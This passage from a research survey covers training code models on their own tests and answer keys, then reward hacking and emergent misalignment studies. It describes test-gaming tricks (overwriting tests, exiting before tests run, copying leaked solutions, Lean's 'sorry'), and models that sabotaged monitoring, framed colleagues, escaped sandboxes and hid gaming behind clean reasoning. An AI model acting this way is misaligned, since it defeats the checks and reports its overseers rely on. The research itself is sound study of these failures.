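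At a 50% error rate, random flips and wrong answer keys are no longer comparable. Random flips at that rate leave J at zero on every problem, and scores in Plesner and colleagues' experiments dropped sharply. When half of the answer keys are wrong, the other half are still right every time the model sees them, which may be why accuracy fell by only a few percent in that case.

When a fault applies to every problem, what the model learns on one problem earns a reward on all the others, whereas learning the mistake in one wrong answer key helps little on the next problem. This is probably why the models in the arithmetic experiment could exploit a tolerance within 50 steps without seeing any problem twice.

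Cai and colleagues used a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, so J was 0.75 or 0.35 depending on the format. Trained without any correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% across six mathematics benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with Rad and colleagues' theory, which predicts improvement at these values of J, and with Egashira and colleagues' experiments, in which format-dependent false negatives only delayed training. With the backward and forward corrections, the model reached 31.2% and 31.9%. But the corrected runs also skipped GRPO's usual standardization, so the comparison doesn't show which change raised the scores.

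The model did not write tests during training in any of these experiments. The closest case is Zhu and Kang's dataset, where the wrong keys were the model's own mistakes. But those keys were all wrong by design and stayed the same throughout training. A model that writes its own tests would get some right, probably more often on easy tasks than on hard ones, and its mistakes could change as it learned.

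## Training runs in which the model writes its own tests or answer key

Several teams have trained models to write both programs and tests, and they report better scores on independent benchmarks. The systems differ in how they check programs. In some, the model chooses only the test inputs, and a trusted program supplies the expected outputs. In others, the model writes whole tests, but human-written tests determine the programs' rewards. In Sol-Ver, the model writes both the programs and the tests, and there is no outside check on whether the programs are right.

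### Sol-Ver: programs and tests from one model

In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built Sol-Ver around Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model first wrote 103,280 programming exercises based on snippets of open-source code. Each round of training then goes as follows.

1. The model writes several programs for each exercise.
2. It writes test inputs, works out the expected output for each input several times, and takes the most common answer.
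3. The system runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes every test, the system treats that program and the tests as correct. Otherwise it skips the exercise.
4. The model trains on the accepted programs and tests by ordinary fine-tuning.
5. It trains again on pairs of answers with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. A program that passed counts as better than one that failed, and an accepted expected output counts as better than the other outputs the model proposed for the same input.

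The system also picks tests that cover as much of the program as possible and have varied expected outputs, so a function that always returns "true" can't pass.

Taking the most common answer removes occasional slips but not a mistake the model makes most of the time. For example, if the model usually counts 1900 as a leap year, its tests will accept the faulty leap-year function and reject the correct one. The DPO step makes this worse, because it uses the correct program as the rejected answer in the pair and trains the model away from it.

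Despite this risk, the scores rose over three rounds. The table gives results on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and on LiveCodeBench.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP: correct programs | 38.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| MBPP: correct expected outputs | 42.7% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| MBPP: FPR of the tests | 12.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| LiveCodeBench: correct programs | 18.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
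| LiveCodeBench: correct expected outputs | 20.1% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
| LiveCodeBench: FPR of the tests | 20.8% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 18.6% |

The benchmarks' own tests decided which programs were correct, so the model wasn't grading its own work. Most of the improvement in programs came in the first round, and some of it may have come from the model learning the expected format, as the Code Llama team suspected of its own gains.

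The tests improved more than the programs did. One exercise was to find the number of whole minutes in a given number of seconds. For 3,781 seconds, the model's test gave the answer as 3 minutes in the first round, 61 in the second and 63, which is correct, in the third.

The falling FPR is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues measured it on 400 wrong programs per benchmark, all written by the model before training. The later tests caught more of those early mistakes, but that doesn't show how often they accept the mistakes the trained model still makes, which are the ones most likely to have passed the filter. In the earlier example of a shared mistake, testing on a fixed set of early programs would not have shown the FPR rising to 100%.

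### How much a weak filter can still help

Lin and colleagues' figures for the untrained model allow a rough estimate of the share of correct programs in the first round's training data. On MBPP, a correct program passed all of the model's tests for 31.4% of problems, and wrong programs passed 12.8% of the time. If both figures describe comparable tests, J is about 0.19. With 38.6% of programs correct before filtering, about 61% of the accepted ones would be correct. This is much better than no filter, but it leaves many wrong programs in the training data. The exercises that the model invented may have been easier or harder than MBPP, so the true share could be quite different.

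Another result seems to contradict this. When the team used the untrained model's tests to choose the best of several programs, accuracy on MBPP fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. But there the team had to choose a program for every problem, even when the tests were bad, while Sol-Ver skips an exercise if no program passes all the tests. It skipped 55% of exercises in the first round. The 38.6% is also the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer, which may be better than a typical random sample.

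The strict rule seems to matter. Accepting programs that passed only some of their tests roughly doubled the number of preference pairs, from 12,525 to 25,525. After the first round, the model trained on the larger set solved 36.0% of MBPP problems, compared with 40.8% under the strict rule and 38.6% before any training. Training on the larger set raised the LiveCodeBench score from 18.2% to 22.4%, but the strict rule raised it to 26.0%. On both benchmarks, requiring a pass rate above 75% worked about as well as requiring 100%.

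Adding tests from an earlier round of the same model helped very little. In its third round, Sol-Ver accepted only programs that passed tests from both its first-round and second-round models. This combination had an accuracy of 51.1% on MBPP, compared with 51.0% for the second-round model alone. The two models had trained on different data, but their tests agreed about three quarters of the time.

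### Taking the expected outputs from a reference program

A developer who already has one correct program for each problem can avoid wrong expected outputs. *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started with 4,977 programming problems, each with one reference program and few or no tests. The model, DeepSeek Coder 5.7B, wrote complete tests, but the system kept only the inputs and ran the reference program to get the outputs. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 1.4 to 184. The model then wrote new programs, and the system added those that passed all the tests to the training data.

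Tests made this way can still miss cases, so the GenX team checked how much the number of tests mattered for training. They ran one round of filtering with the dataset's original tests, about 5 per problem, and one with the enlarged set. More programs passed the original tests, but the models trained on them were slightly worse. They solved 20.9% of introductory problems and 1.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 21.5% and 3.2% for models trained using the enlarged set. These differences are weak evidence because the evaluation used only 100 problems at each level.

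Three rounds of training raised the full system's pass rate on HumanEval from 39.0% to 45.6%. But performance on interview-level problems was best after the first round, and on introductory problems after the second.

*Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, also takes the outputs from a reference program, but uses a language model to write a small program that generates the inputs. Another generated program checks that each input obeys the problem's rules, such as a limit on the length of a list. The team ran the resulting tests on wrong solutions written by models imitating programmers of different skill levels. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the generators, the tests caught 95.6% of the wrong solutions, compared with 89.3% for the dataset's original tests. A reduced set of about 20 tests per problem caught 94.7%, but the team had chosen those tests using wrong solutions of the same kind.

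The team then used each set of tests for reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the average score on three coding benchmarks was 57.2% before training, 57.9% with the original tests and 59.4% with the new ones. Chambon and colleagues, by contrast, saw slightly lower scores after adding tests to problems they had already cleaned. Both differences are small, and the Themis results have no error estimates.

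Ye and colleagues found a clearer problem with KodCode, a synthetic dataset with tests written by a language model. When they trained the same model on 10,000 KodCode problems, its rewards quickly rose to almost 1, leaving GRPO almost nothing to learn from, and the average score fell to 56.7%. The team blames severe false positives, but easy problems would have the same effect. Removing the easy problems and those with few tests raised the score to 57.7%. Replacing the tests with better ones then raised it to 58.8%, which is better evidence that the tests themselves mattered.

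### Rewarding tests that tell right from wrong

A developer can train the model to write better tests instead of replacing its expected outputs. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe CURE, a system in which one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. CURE uses human-written tests to identify the correct programs, and each program's reward is the number of these tests it passes.

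A model-written test is rewarded for separating correct programs from wrong ones. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it, so a valid test that is too easy earns little. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

The formula behind this reward is closely related to Youden's J. Suppose a share c of the model's tests are correct. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability a, and an incorrect test with probability w. A correct program passes every correct test and, in this model, fails every incorrect one. The difference between the two programs' pass rates is

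μ = c × (1 − a) − (1 − c) × w,

which is J for a single test. If μ is positive and the tests are independent, the chance that a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

For example, if c is 0.8, a is 0.4 and w is 0.1, μ is 0.46. But a and w are averages over all wrong programs, and they can be much higher for programs that make the same mistake as the tests. If such a program passes 90% of the correct tests and half of the incorrect ones, its μ is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02. With enough tests, it will score higher than the correct program.

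In the CURE team's experiment, the reward based on μ reduced both kinds of error. When the team rewarded a test only for letting all correct programs pass, a was 42.2% and w was 14.7%. With the reward based on μ, a was 36.5% and w was 9.1%. Training also raised the share of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's LiveCodeBench tests that were correct from 35.7% to 81.4%, and the share of problems it solved on the first attempt from 33.5% to 40.5%.

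In these runs, human-written tests still decided the programs' rewards. The team also trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using only tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model that CURE had already trained. After 150 steps, the improvement was comparable to that from human-written tests. This is good evidence that model-written tests can work as the only direct reward. However, the test writer had learned from human-written tests. It was also a different model from the one writing the programs, so the two were less likely to share mistakes than if one untrained model had done both jobs.

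In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar division of labor to bugs in real software, training one 72-billion-parameter model in two roles. As BugFixer, the model earns a reward if its repair passes all the tests that came with the problem. As TestWriter, it earns a reward if its test fails on the original software and passes after the developers' own fix is applied.

This rule can reward an inadequate test. Suppose a leap-year function checks only for divisibility by 4, and the developers' fix adds the rules for century years. A test that checks only 1900 fails before the fix and passes after it, so it earns the reward. But it would also accept a bad repair that treats no century year as a leap year, which is wrong for 2000. Yang and colleagues report that such false positives occasionally occurred during training because the tests didn't cover enough of the bug, and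 give examples in an appendix.

Those false positives affected the training of the TestWriter but not the BugFixer's rewards, which came from trusted tests. The model's own tests affect its repairs only after training, when the system writes 40 repairs and 40 tests for each bug and picks the repair that does best. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, this raised the share solved from 48.0%, with one repair and one test, to 60.4%. That was better than choosing the most common repair, but below what perfect selection among the 40 repairs would have achieved.

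| System | Source of the expected outputs | Outside help during training |
|---|---|---|
| Sol-Ver | The model being trained | Code snippets and templates for exercises, but no answers |
| GenX | A reference program | One reference program per problem and some existing tests |
| Themis | A reference program | Reference programs and a separate model to write input generators |
| CURE | The model being trained | Human-written tests |
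| Kimi-Dev | The model being trained | Trusted tests, developers' fixes and worked examples from DeepSeek-R1 |

All five teams measured final performance with benchmark tests that the trained model hadn't written. But only Sol-Ver relies solely on the model's own tests to choose which programs enter the training data, so the success of the other systems provides little evidence about what happens when a program and its only tests share a mistake.

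### What running a program can settle

Some systems need no written expected outputs because they ask the model questions about programs and get the answers by running them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model proposes a short program and an input, and the system runs the program on that input. If the program has valid syntax, is safe to run and gives the same output each time, the system stores the output as the answer key. The model trains by trying to predict the output.

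An answer key made by running a program is reliable for questions about what the program does. If a function returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4, running it on 1900 gives "yes", which is the right answer to "what does this function return for 1900?" but the wrong answer to "was 1900 a leap year?" Running the function can't show whether it was meant to identify leap years.

The same gap appears in another of the system's tasks, where the model writes a description of an existing program and several inputs for it. Running the program produces the outputs but doesn't check whether the description is accurate.

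In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested both kinds of question with Qwen3-4B-Base. In each round, the model writes about 3,000 tasks, tries each valid one eight times, and trains on samples of its own reasoning whose final answers match the key. Each task is to predict what a program or function will output.

They began with mistakes the model already made about Python. Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so 54.5 becomes 54. The untrained model rounded such numbers the wrong way in about 61% of its attempts. After three rounds of training on answer keys produced by running the programs, the error rate was 4% in both runs. When the model's own predictions served as the key, the error rate was 67% in one run and 42% in the other. Training on keys from running the code also reduced mistakes about division with negative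 numbers, from about 41% to 10% in one run and 6% in the other.

So a model can correct its own mistakes when the code's output contradicts them. Chauhan and colleagues then looked at a mistake about what the task means.

### A misreading and its three gates

The team fine-tuned the model to read "at most n" as "less than n". For the list 4, 7, 9, 12, the number of values that are at most 9 is 3, but the misreading gives 2. They planted a strong and a weak version of the error. On test questions that exposed it, the model gave the misread answer in 92% of attempts with the strong version and 75% with the weak one.

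In the training loop, the model writes a specification in English, such as "count the prices that are at most n", and a matching program. It then has to answer from the specification alone. A training task can correct the misreading directly only if it meets three conditions.

The model has to generate a task on which the misreading gives a wrong answer, so the limit has to be in the list. With the list above and a limit of 10, both readings give 3, and the model can't learn the difference from that task.

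The answer key has to be the correct count. If the model misreads the problem and generates the key with its own program that counts values less than 9, the key is 2 and training rewards the misreading.

The loop keeps only tasks that the model gets right one to seven times out of eight, a range the paper calls the **pass band**. If the model never gets a task right, there is no correct sample to train on.

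Chauhan and colleagues compared three versions of the loop. One took the answer key from the model's own program. Another took it from a program written to the same specification by the original model, before the error was planted. A control version left out tasks on this topic. The table gives the share of correct answers after three rounds on questions that expose the misreading.

| Run | Before training | Key from its own program | No such tasks | Key from the original model's program |
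|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strong planting, second run | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weak planting, first run | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weak planting, second run | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

The model's own program never helped. In three rounds the team audited, its key matched the misreading on all 1,302 tasks they could check. They acknowledge that this is close to true by construction, because the planted examples had taught the model to write programs that follow the misreading. In the weak version, the misreading rose from 75% of answers to 83% and 88%. In the strong version it fell to 81%, but other wrong answers took its place.

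The original model's program gave the correct count on 88% to 94% of the tasks in the rounds the team checked. The remaining programs crashed, and no sample could match a crash, so these failures never entered the training data. One of the strong runs continued for six rounds and reached 88% correct.

### Why a correct key can still fail

The team also planted a second error, counting positions from zero. When asked for the first smallest number in a list, the model gave the second smallest. The model with the strongly planted error did this almost every time.

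In the first round, the original model's program gave the right key on 395 of 428 such tasks, but only one task entered the training data. Over six rounds, 1, 3, 14, 15, 12 and 28 tasks were admitted, and the error rate fell only from 100% to 96%. The model almost never gave the correct answer, so its answers almost never matched the key when the key was right.

If each attempt is right with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in eight is

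1 − (1 − q)⁸.

This is 83% at q = 20%, about 8% at 1%, and less than 1% at 0.1%. Training therefore rarely corrects an error that the model makes nearly every time. GRPO has the same problem when every attempt in a group fails. Chauhan and colleagues suggest more samples, hints or demonstrations from a teacher to get learning started, but didn't try them.

With "at most n", the model answered correctly just often enough for training to start improving it. In the run that reached 58%, the number of admitted tasks rose from 9 to 38 to 76 over the first three rounds. Each round made correct answers more common, so more tasks were admitted in the next. However, the run that started with the fewest tasks improved fastest, so the early counts were a poor guide to speed.

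The gates don't explain every change, either. In a later run, the position error hardly moved for several rounds, then fell from nearly 100% to 61%. Only 8 tasks on that topic had entered training when the error began to fall, and the researchers don't know what caused the drop.

### A new mistake beside the old one

Fixing the misreading introduced a different error. For the list 4, 7, 9, 11 and a limit of 10, the correct count is 3. The old misreading also gave 3, because no value equals the limit. After the fix, the model often answered 4, because it counted the 11.

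The team calls this a *replacement rule*. On questions where the limit wasn't in the list, the share of answers above the correct count rose from 7% to 38% in the run that reached 58%, and reached 18% to 24% in the other three runs. Overcounting was most common when the next value was just above the limit, and it never occurred when the list had no value above the limit.

The training data did little to train the model out of this rule. Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks on the topic had a limit that wasn't in the list. On all the others, "count everything up to the limit" gives the same answer as "count everything up to the nearest value at or above the limit". The original model left the limit out of the list in 79 of 150 tasks on the same topic. Every example the team used to plant the error had the limit in the list, so the near absence of tasks without it was a side effect of how they planted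 the error.

A developer who tested only for the original misreading would have missed the new error. After six rounds, accuracy on the questions that tested for that misreading was 88%. But on 50 questions where the misreading had led to the correct answer, the number for which the model's most likely answer was correct fell from 37 to 23.

Some of the reasoning that the model trained on was also wrong. In one accepted sample, it listed the values below 9 as 7, 1, 13 and 7. Its count of 4 was correct only because it had left out the 9 and included the 13. Of the 840 accepted samples that the researchers could analyze, 95 (11%) included a value above the limit, and 241 (29%) began by stating the misreading. Values above the limit were more common at the start, when they appeared in 18 of 69 samples across the four runs. The answer key was correct in these cases, but the reasoning behind the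 matching answers resembled the new mistake.

The researchers can't say whether the one-sided tasks, the bad reasoning or the planted examples caused the replacement rule. They saw similar but less consistent effects after correcting the natural mistakes about Python. For example, the model began to give 9 as the remainder when −90 is divided by 9, though the remainder is 0. A weaker form of this error also appeared in one control run, so training on corrections can't be its only cause.

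### Getting the key from another model

The improvement to between 23% and 58% is probably more than a developer should expect from asking another model for the key. Chauhan and colleagues knew which error they had planted and chose a key writer that didn't have it. A developer wouldn't know which errors to avoid, and a model from another company might make the same ones. Even the original model sometimes counted positions from zero, so its keys were wrong on 5% to 8% of the position tasks in the strong runs and 26% to 34% in the weak ones.

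The experiment was also small. It used one 4-billion-parameter model, two runs for each version and, in the runs with planted errors, at most a few hundred training examples per round. Results varied widely between runs, with 58% and 28% from the same planted model. The loop used expert iteration and questions about outputs, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning or to a model that learns by writing programs.

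An independent answer key also depends on the question being right. To prevent the replacement rule, the team asked the model for tasks in which the limit didn't appear in the list, but none of the 2,061 tasks they could check met that requirement. The model often changed the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". Under that wording, the misread count is the correct answer, so a program from the original model that follows the specification agrees with it. The original model made the same kind of change in 36 of the 124 tasks where it had kept the limit in the list, so the planted error didn't cause this behavior.

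The researchers had assumed that whenever the two programs gave the same key, the limit was missing from the list. In one run, they used this agreement to choose extra training examples, adding 51 to 83 tasks per round that the model had answered "correctly" all eight times. They later inspected the inputs and found that all of those tasks had the limit in the list and a key that matched the misreading.

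## Test gaming observed in large-scale training

A leap-year function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year is a real attempt at the task, but it can pass a weak test. A program can also pass, even if it contains no leap-year rule, by interfering with the testing, for example by ending before any test runs or by changing the recorded result. This is *test gaming*, a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. The term describes what happens when the task or its check leaves a loophole. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) points out that it doesn't imply a human-like intention to cheat.

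Programs that game the tests and genuine but buggy attempts that pass them are both false positives, so a false positive rate doesn't distinguish them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* scored programs with a secure checker and an insecure one, and used the difference as a measure of gaming. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts that the insecure checker had too few tests to catch. *SimHack* (2026) instead labels the two kinds separately. It counts a program as a hack only if the program exploits a planted loophole, and puts programs that fit the examples but miss edge cases in a category for other failures.

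### How a rare shortcut becomes a habit

Suppose a model solves a hard exercise in 2% of its attempts and takes a shortcut in 0.1%, and the tests accept both. Expert iteration discards all the other attempts, so the shortcut goes from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 21 accepted solutions. If the model never solves the exercise, every accepted solution is a shortcut. GRPO can reinforce the shortcut just as strongly, because a lone accepted attempt in a group gets a very large advantage.

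The shortcut can then spread to other exercises, because stopping the tests works wherever the same testing software is used. Similarly, the word "python" earned a reward on every sum in the arithmetic experiments. Forgetting about 1900, by contrast, earns no reward on a sorting task.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports that in an early run the model found copies of the reference solution that the developers had left in the environment. It did this in 12% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks, but those attempts made up 43% of the ones that earned a reward. An attempt that used a copy was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. Better unit tests wouldn't have helped much, because a copied reference solution is probably correct. The team removed the copies and protected the test files from tampering.

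Training can't reinforce a shortcut that the model never tries. EleutherAI couldn't get high rates of gaming in any reinforcement learning run it could feasibly study.

### Anthropic's November 2025 study

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by telling the model about the shortcuts in advance. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the design at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

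In one version, the prompt described the shortcuts, and in the other, the model first trained on synthetic documents that described them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. In both versions, the model went through reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to the shortcuts. Any program that passed the tests earned the reward, even if it used a shortcut.

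The researchers then used six evaluations to look for *emergent misalignment*, harmful behavior that spreads well beyond what the model was trained to do. In some, they asked the model about its goals and values. In others, they put it in a scenario where it could disrupt a system for monitoring its behavior, frame a human colleague for misconduct, or accept an offer to help it escape.

According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the wider bad behavior appeared when the model learned to game the tests during training. This behavior, which was not part of the coding tasks, included considering malicious goals, cooperating with bad actors, pretending to share its developers' values and sabotaging research.

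Three changes to training reduced the wider misbehavior: preventing the gaming, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that gaming the tests is acceptable. With this prompt, the model still learns to game the tests, but doing so no longer breaks a rule, which may be why it doesn't lead to other rule-breaking.

### Attempts to reproduce it

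Golechha and colleagues ran the experiment on four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Their prompts described the shortcuts and told the models not to use them. All four learned to use them anyway in most runs. When the models got their information about the shortcuts only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to game the tests, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models didn't.

Gaming was easier to produce than broad misalignment. The Olmo models framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of attempts in the document runs, but their misalignment rates on most other evaluations were below 10%. The model that reached 65% had a comparison run with the shortcuts disabled, and that run also drifted slightly toward misalignment. Inoculation prompting showed no clear benefit.

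A stronger drift penalty could also make gaming harder to see. In two pairs of runs, models trained with the penalty more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem and then gamed the tests, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed the gaming.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. The 103 programming problems had deliberately wrong tests, like the shared-error suite for leap years, so an ordinary correct program would fail. The prompt included hints about the shortcuts. In the runs that learned to game the tests, the rate of gaming approached 100% within 24 updates, and a combined score for misaligned behavior rose to between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs that never learned to game the tests showed no such rise.

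In this experiment, inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to game. Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to approve of reward hacking, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but its stated approval poorly predicted how training would change it. After reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores were higher, from 0.37 to 0.55.

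### Gaming that stayed on graded tasks

In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, which shares some authors with the 2025 study. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, which the blog calls "Hacker Opus", gamed many other benchmarks. Exame reports that the model also broke out of an isolated environment and tried to obtain credentials in simulated cybersecurity tests.

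When a task didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, the model behaved no worse than regular Claude Opus. It refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack, and it refused to escape to the open internet. But it would do both if the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment.

This limit would do little to protect a developer who uses self-training, because every task in the loop is graded. Gaming confined to graded tasks could still fill the training data with wrong solutions.

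### Why the two accounts differ

Two other groups trained models in flawed environments and found that the models gamed them without becoming extremely misaligned. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in a diverse set of exploitable coding environments. Both models learned to game the tests, and the behavior generalized to environments with a different structure.

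In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B in some of the same environments. They then tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that passing requires gaming or special-casing. Its gaming rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Extreme misalignment stayed near zero, although harmful actions became slightly more common in one set of workplace scenarios.

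| Study | How the model learned of the shortcuts | Wider misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Prompt or documents, then training | Broad |
| Golechha and colleagues | Prompt or documents, then training | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Prompt, then training | Clear increase |
| Qi and colleagues | Training in flawed environments | Mainly on graded tasks |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Training in flawed environments | None that was extreme |
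| Khursheed and colleagues | Training in flawed environments | Slight increase, none extreme |

In all the studies that found broad misbehavior, researchers had told the model about the shortcuts before or during training. This may matter because the model can also learn from a hint that a shortcut is wrong. In Golechha and colleagues' prompts, using a shortcut meant disobeying an explicit instruction, so training rewarded disobedience as well as gaming. A model that finds a flaw by itself may get no sign that exploiting it is wrong.

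The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their models, environments and evaluations. GPT-OSS 20B appears on both sides of the comparison. After training with hints, it disrupted the monitoring system in 18% of attempts, but Khursheed and colleagues used different scenarios, so their results aren't directly comparable. GPT-OSS 120B showed little wider misalignment even with hints.

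The starting model may matter too. MacDiarmid and colleagues began with a pretrained base model, according to Mowshowitz, while Qi and colleagues compared theirs with the regular Opus. Perhaps training in good character keeps gaming from spreading. Khursheed and colleagues tested part of this idea by first teaching GPT-OSS 20B a written set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, but it still learned to game coding tests. Continuing to reward it for following the rules in about a quarter of each training step didn't help, because those rewards came from single-turn questions and the lesson didn't carry over to coding. Extreme misalignment was near zero with or without the rules, so the experiment can't show whether character training prevents it.

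Astral Codex Ten suggests that an innocent explanation for bad behavior may keep it from spreading to other situations. In earlier work on emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code made it harmful in general, but not if the user had asked for the code for a cybersecurity class. Passing a training task might serve as a similar explanation. That would fit with inoculation prompting having worked in two of the studies, but not with Golechha and colleagues' failure to reproduce that result.

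Different rules can produce the same behavior during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right end of a game level. It learned to run right, which looked the same as seeking the coin until the coin was somewhere else. A model that games tests might likewise have learned "satisfy the grader" or "ignore what the developers want". Only the second rule predicts harm when there is no grader. Qi and colleagues' results fit the first rule much better, since adding a visible grader brought the bad behavior back.

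Golechha and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that their models had memorized three simple shortcuts, and that a wider variety of shortcuts would teach a general habit of seeking reward and produce more misalignment. The studies by Qi and by Yudelson used many flawed environments and found gaming that generalized, but neither found the broad misalignment that this hypothesis predicts.

It may also be too strong to call behavior without a grader "unchanged". John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, commented that automatic graders can be hacked, while graders who apply looser standards can only be flattered or nudged. As Astral Codex Ten understands him, models treat human users more like the graders with looser standards, which would make the models' misbehavior subtler. Tests of whether a model will help a terrorist wouldn't detect this subtler misbehavior.

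### Rates in current models

The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 that includes a reward-hacking benchmark. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* repeats the rates TechCrunch reported for 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
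| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Gray Swan's announcement differs slightly from the press account, giving 0.7% as the lowest rate and naming GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol among the best models.

These figures measure how finished models behave in Gray Swan's scenarios but don't identify the cause. A model with a low rate may have trained in environments with few flaws or had extra training against gaming. It may also recognize this kind of test.

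*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to identifying a cause by comparing two related DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the same base model, using rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning is therefore a plausible cause, but the two models' training also differed in other ways. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that the written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcuts in 72% of the episodes.

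### When the model can write the test

In most of this research, the model could exploit the tests but didn't write them, because they came with the environment. A few experiments come closer to self-training.

*SimHack* uses medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt names the function that will run the tests but doesn't show it, so the model can write its own version. The flawed checker then runs that version. A program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 points for passing either the true tests or the model's own. A wrong program that compiles and has an empty test therefore earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution.

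*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports that Qwen3-4B learned to game a coding environment where it could overwrite the tests. The researchers tried inoculation prompting and two ways of penalizing attempts that a detector flagged. With the best method, the model performed about as well as one trained without the loophole. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, one of four planted flaws involved self-evaluation, and models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

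In the two coding environments, the model replaced tests it was supposed to leave alone. In a system like Sol-Ver, the model's job includes writing the tests, so it can produce a useless test without tampering. Suppose 10% of a model's test suites accept every program, and the other 90% accept one program in five. If the system keeps each suite whose program passes, it keeps 10 useless suites for every 18 useful ones. Training on the accepted suites then raises the useless share from 10% to 36% in one round, even if the model never reasons about gaming.

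Sol-Ver's rules for choosing tests exclude empty tests but not easy ones, which can run every line of a leap-year program without checking the year 1900. CURE discourages easy tests, but it needs human-written tests to identify the wrong programs. Without those human-written tests, a suite that accepts every program can't be distinguished from a good suite applied to correct programs.

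## Proof assistants and program verifiers as checkers

A model can make a test suite useless by choosing easy examples, but a formal checker accepts a solution only with a proof that covers every input. The developer still has to trust the proof-checking software and the specification being proved, and language models have got around both.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are code. Most people write proofs using *tactics*, short commands such as "simplify this expression" or "consider two cases", and Lean works out the individual logical steps. The result is a *proof term*, which contains every step of the argument. A small program called the *kernel* then uses a fixed set of rules to check that the term proves the theorem.

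For the earlier theorem about the sum of two even integers, the proof term works like a function. It takes a and b, a number m with a = 2m, and a number n with b = 2n, and returns m + n with a proof that a + b = 2(m + n). The kernel checks that the output has the required form for any inputs, much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return a number doesn't return text.

The kernel checks a proof term the same way regardless of where it came from. A tactic may contain a bug and a language model may produce a wrong proof, but the kernel rejects any term with a missing step. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel, the axioms, and the software that passes the proof to the kernel and reports the verdict.

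Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unfinished parts of a proof. Lean gives a warning but treats the missing part as proved, so a training loop has to reject any proof that depends on "sorry".

### How Verus checks a program

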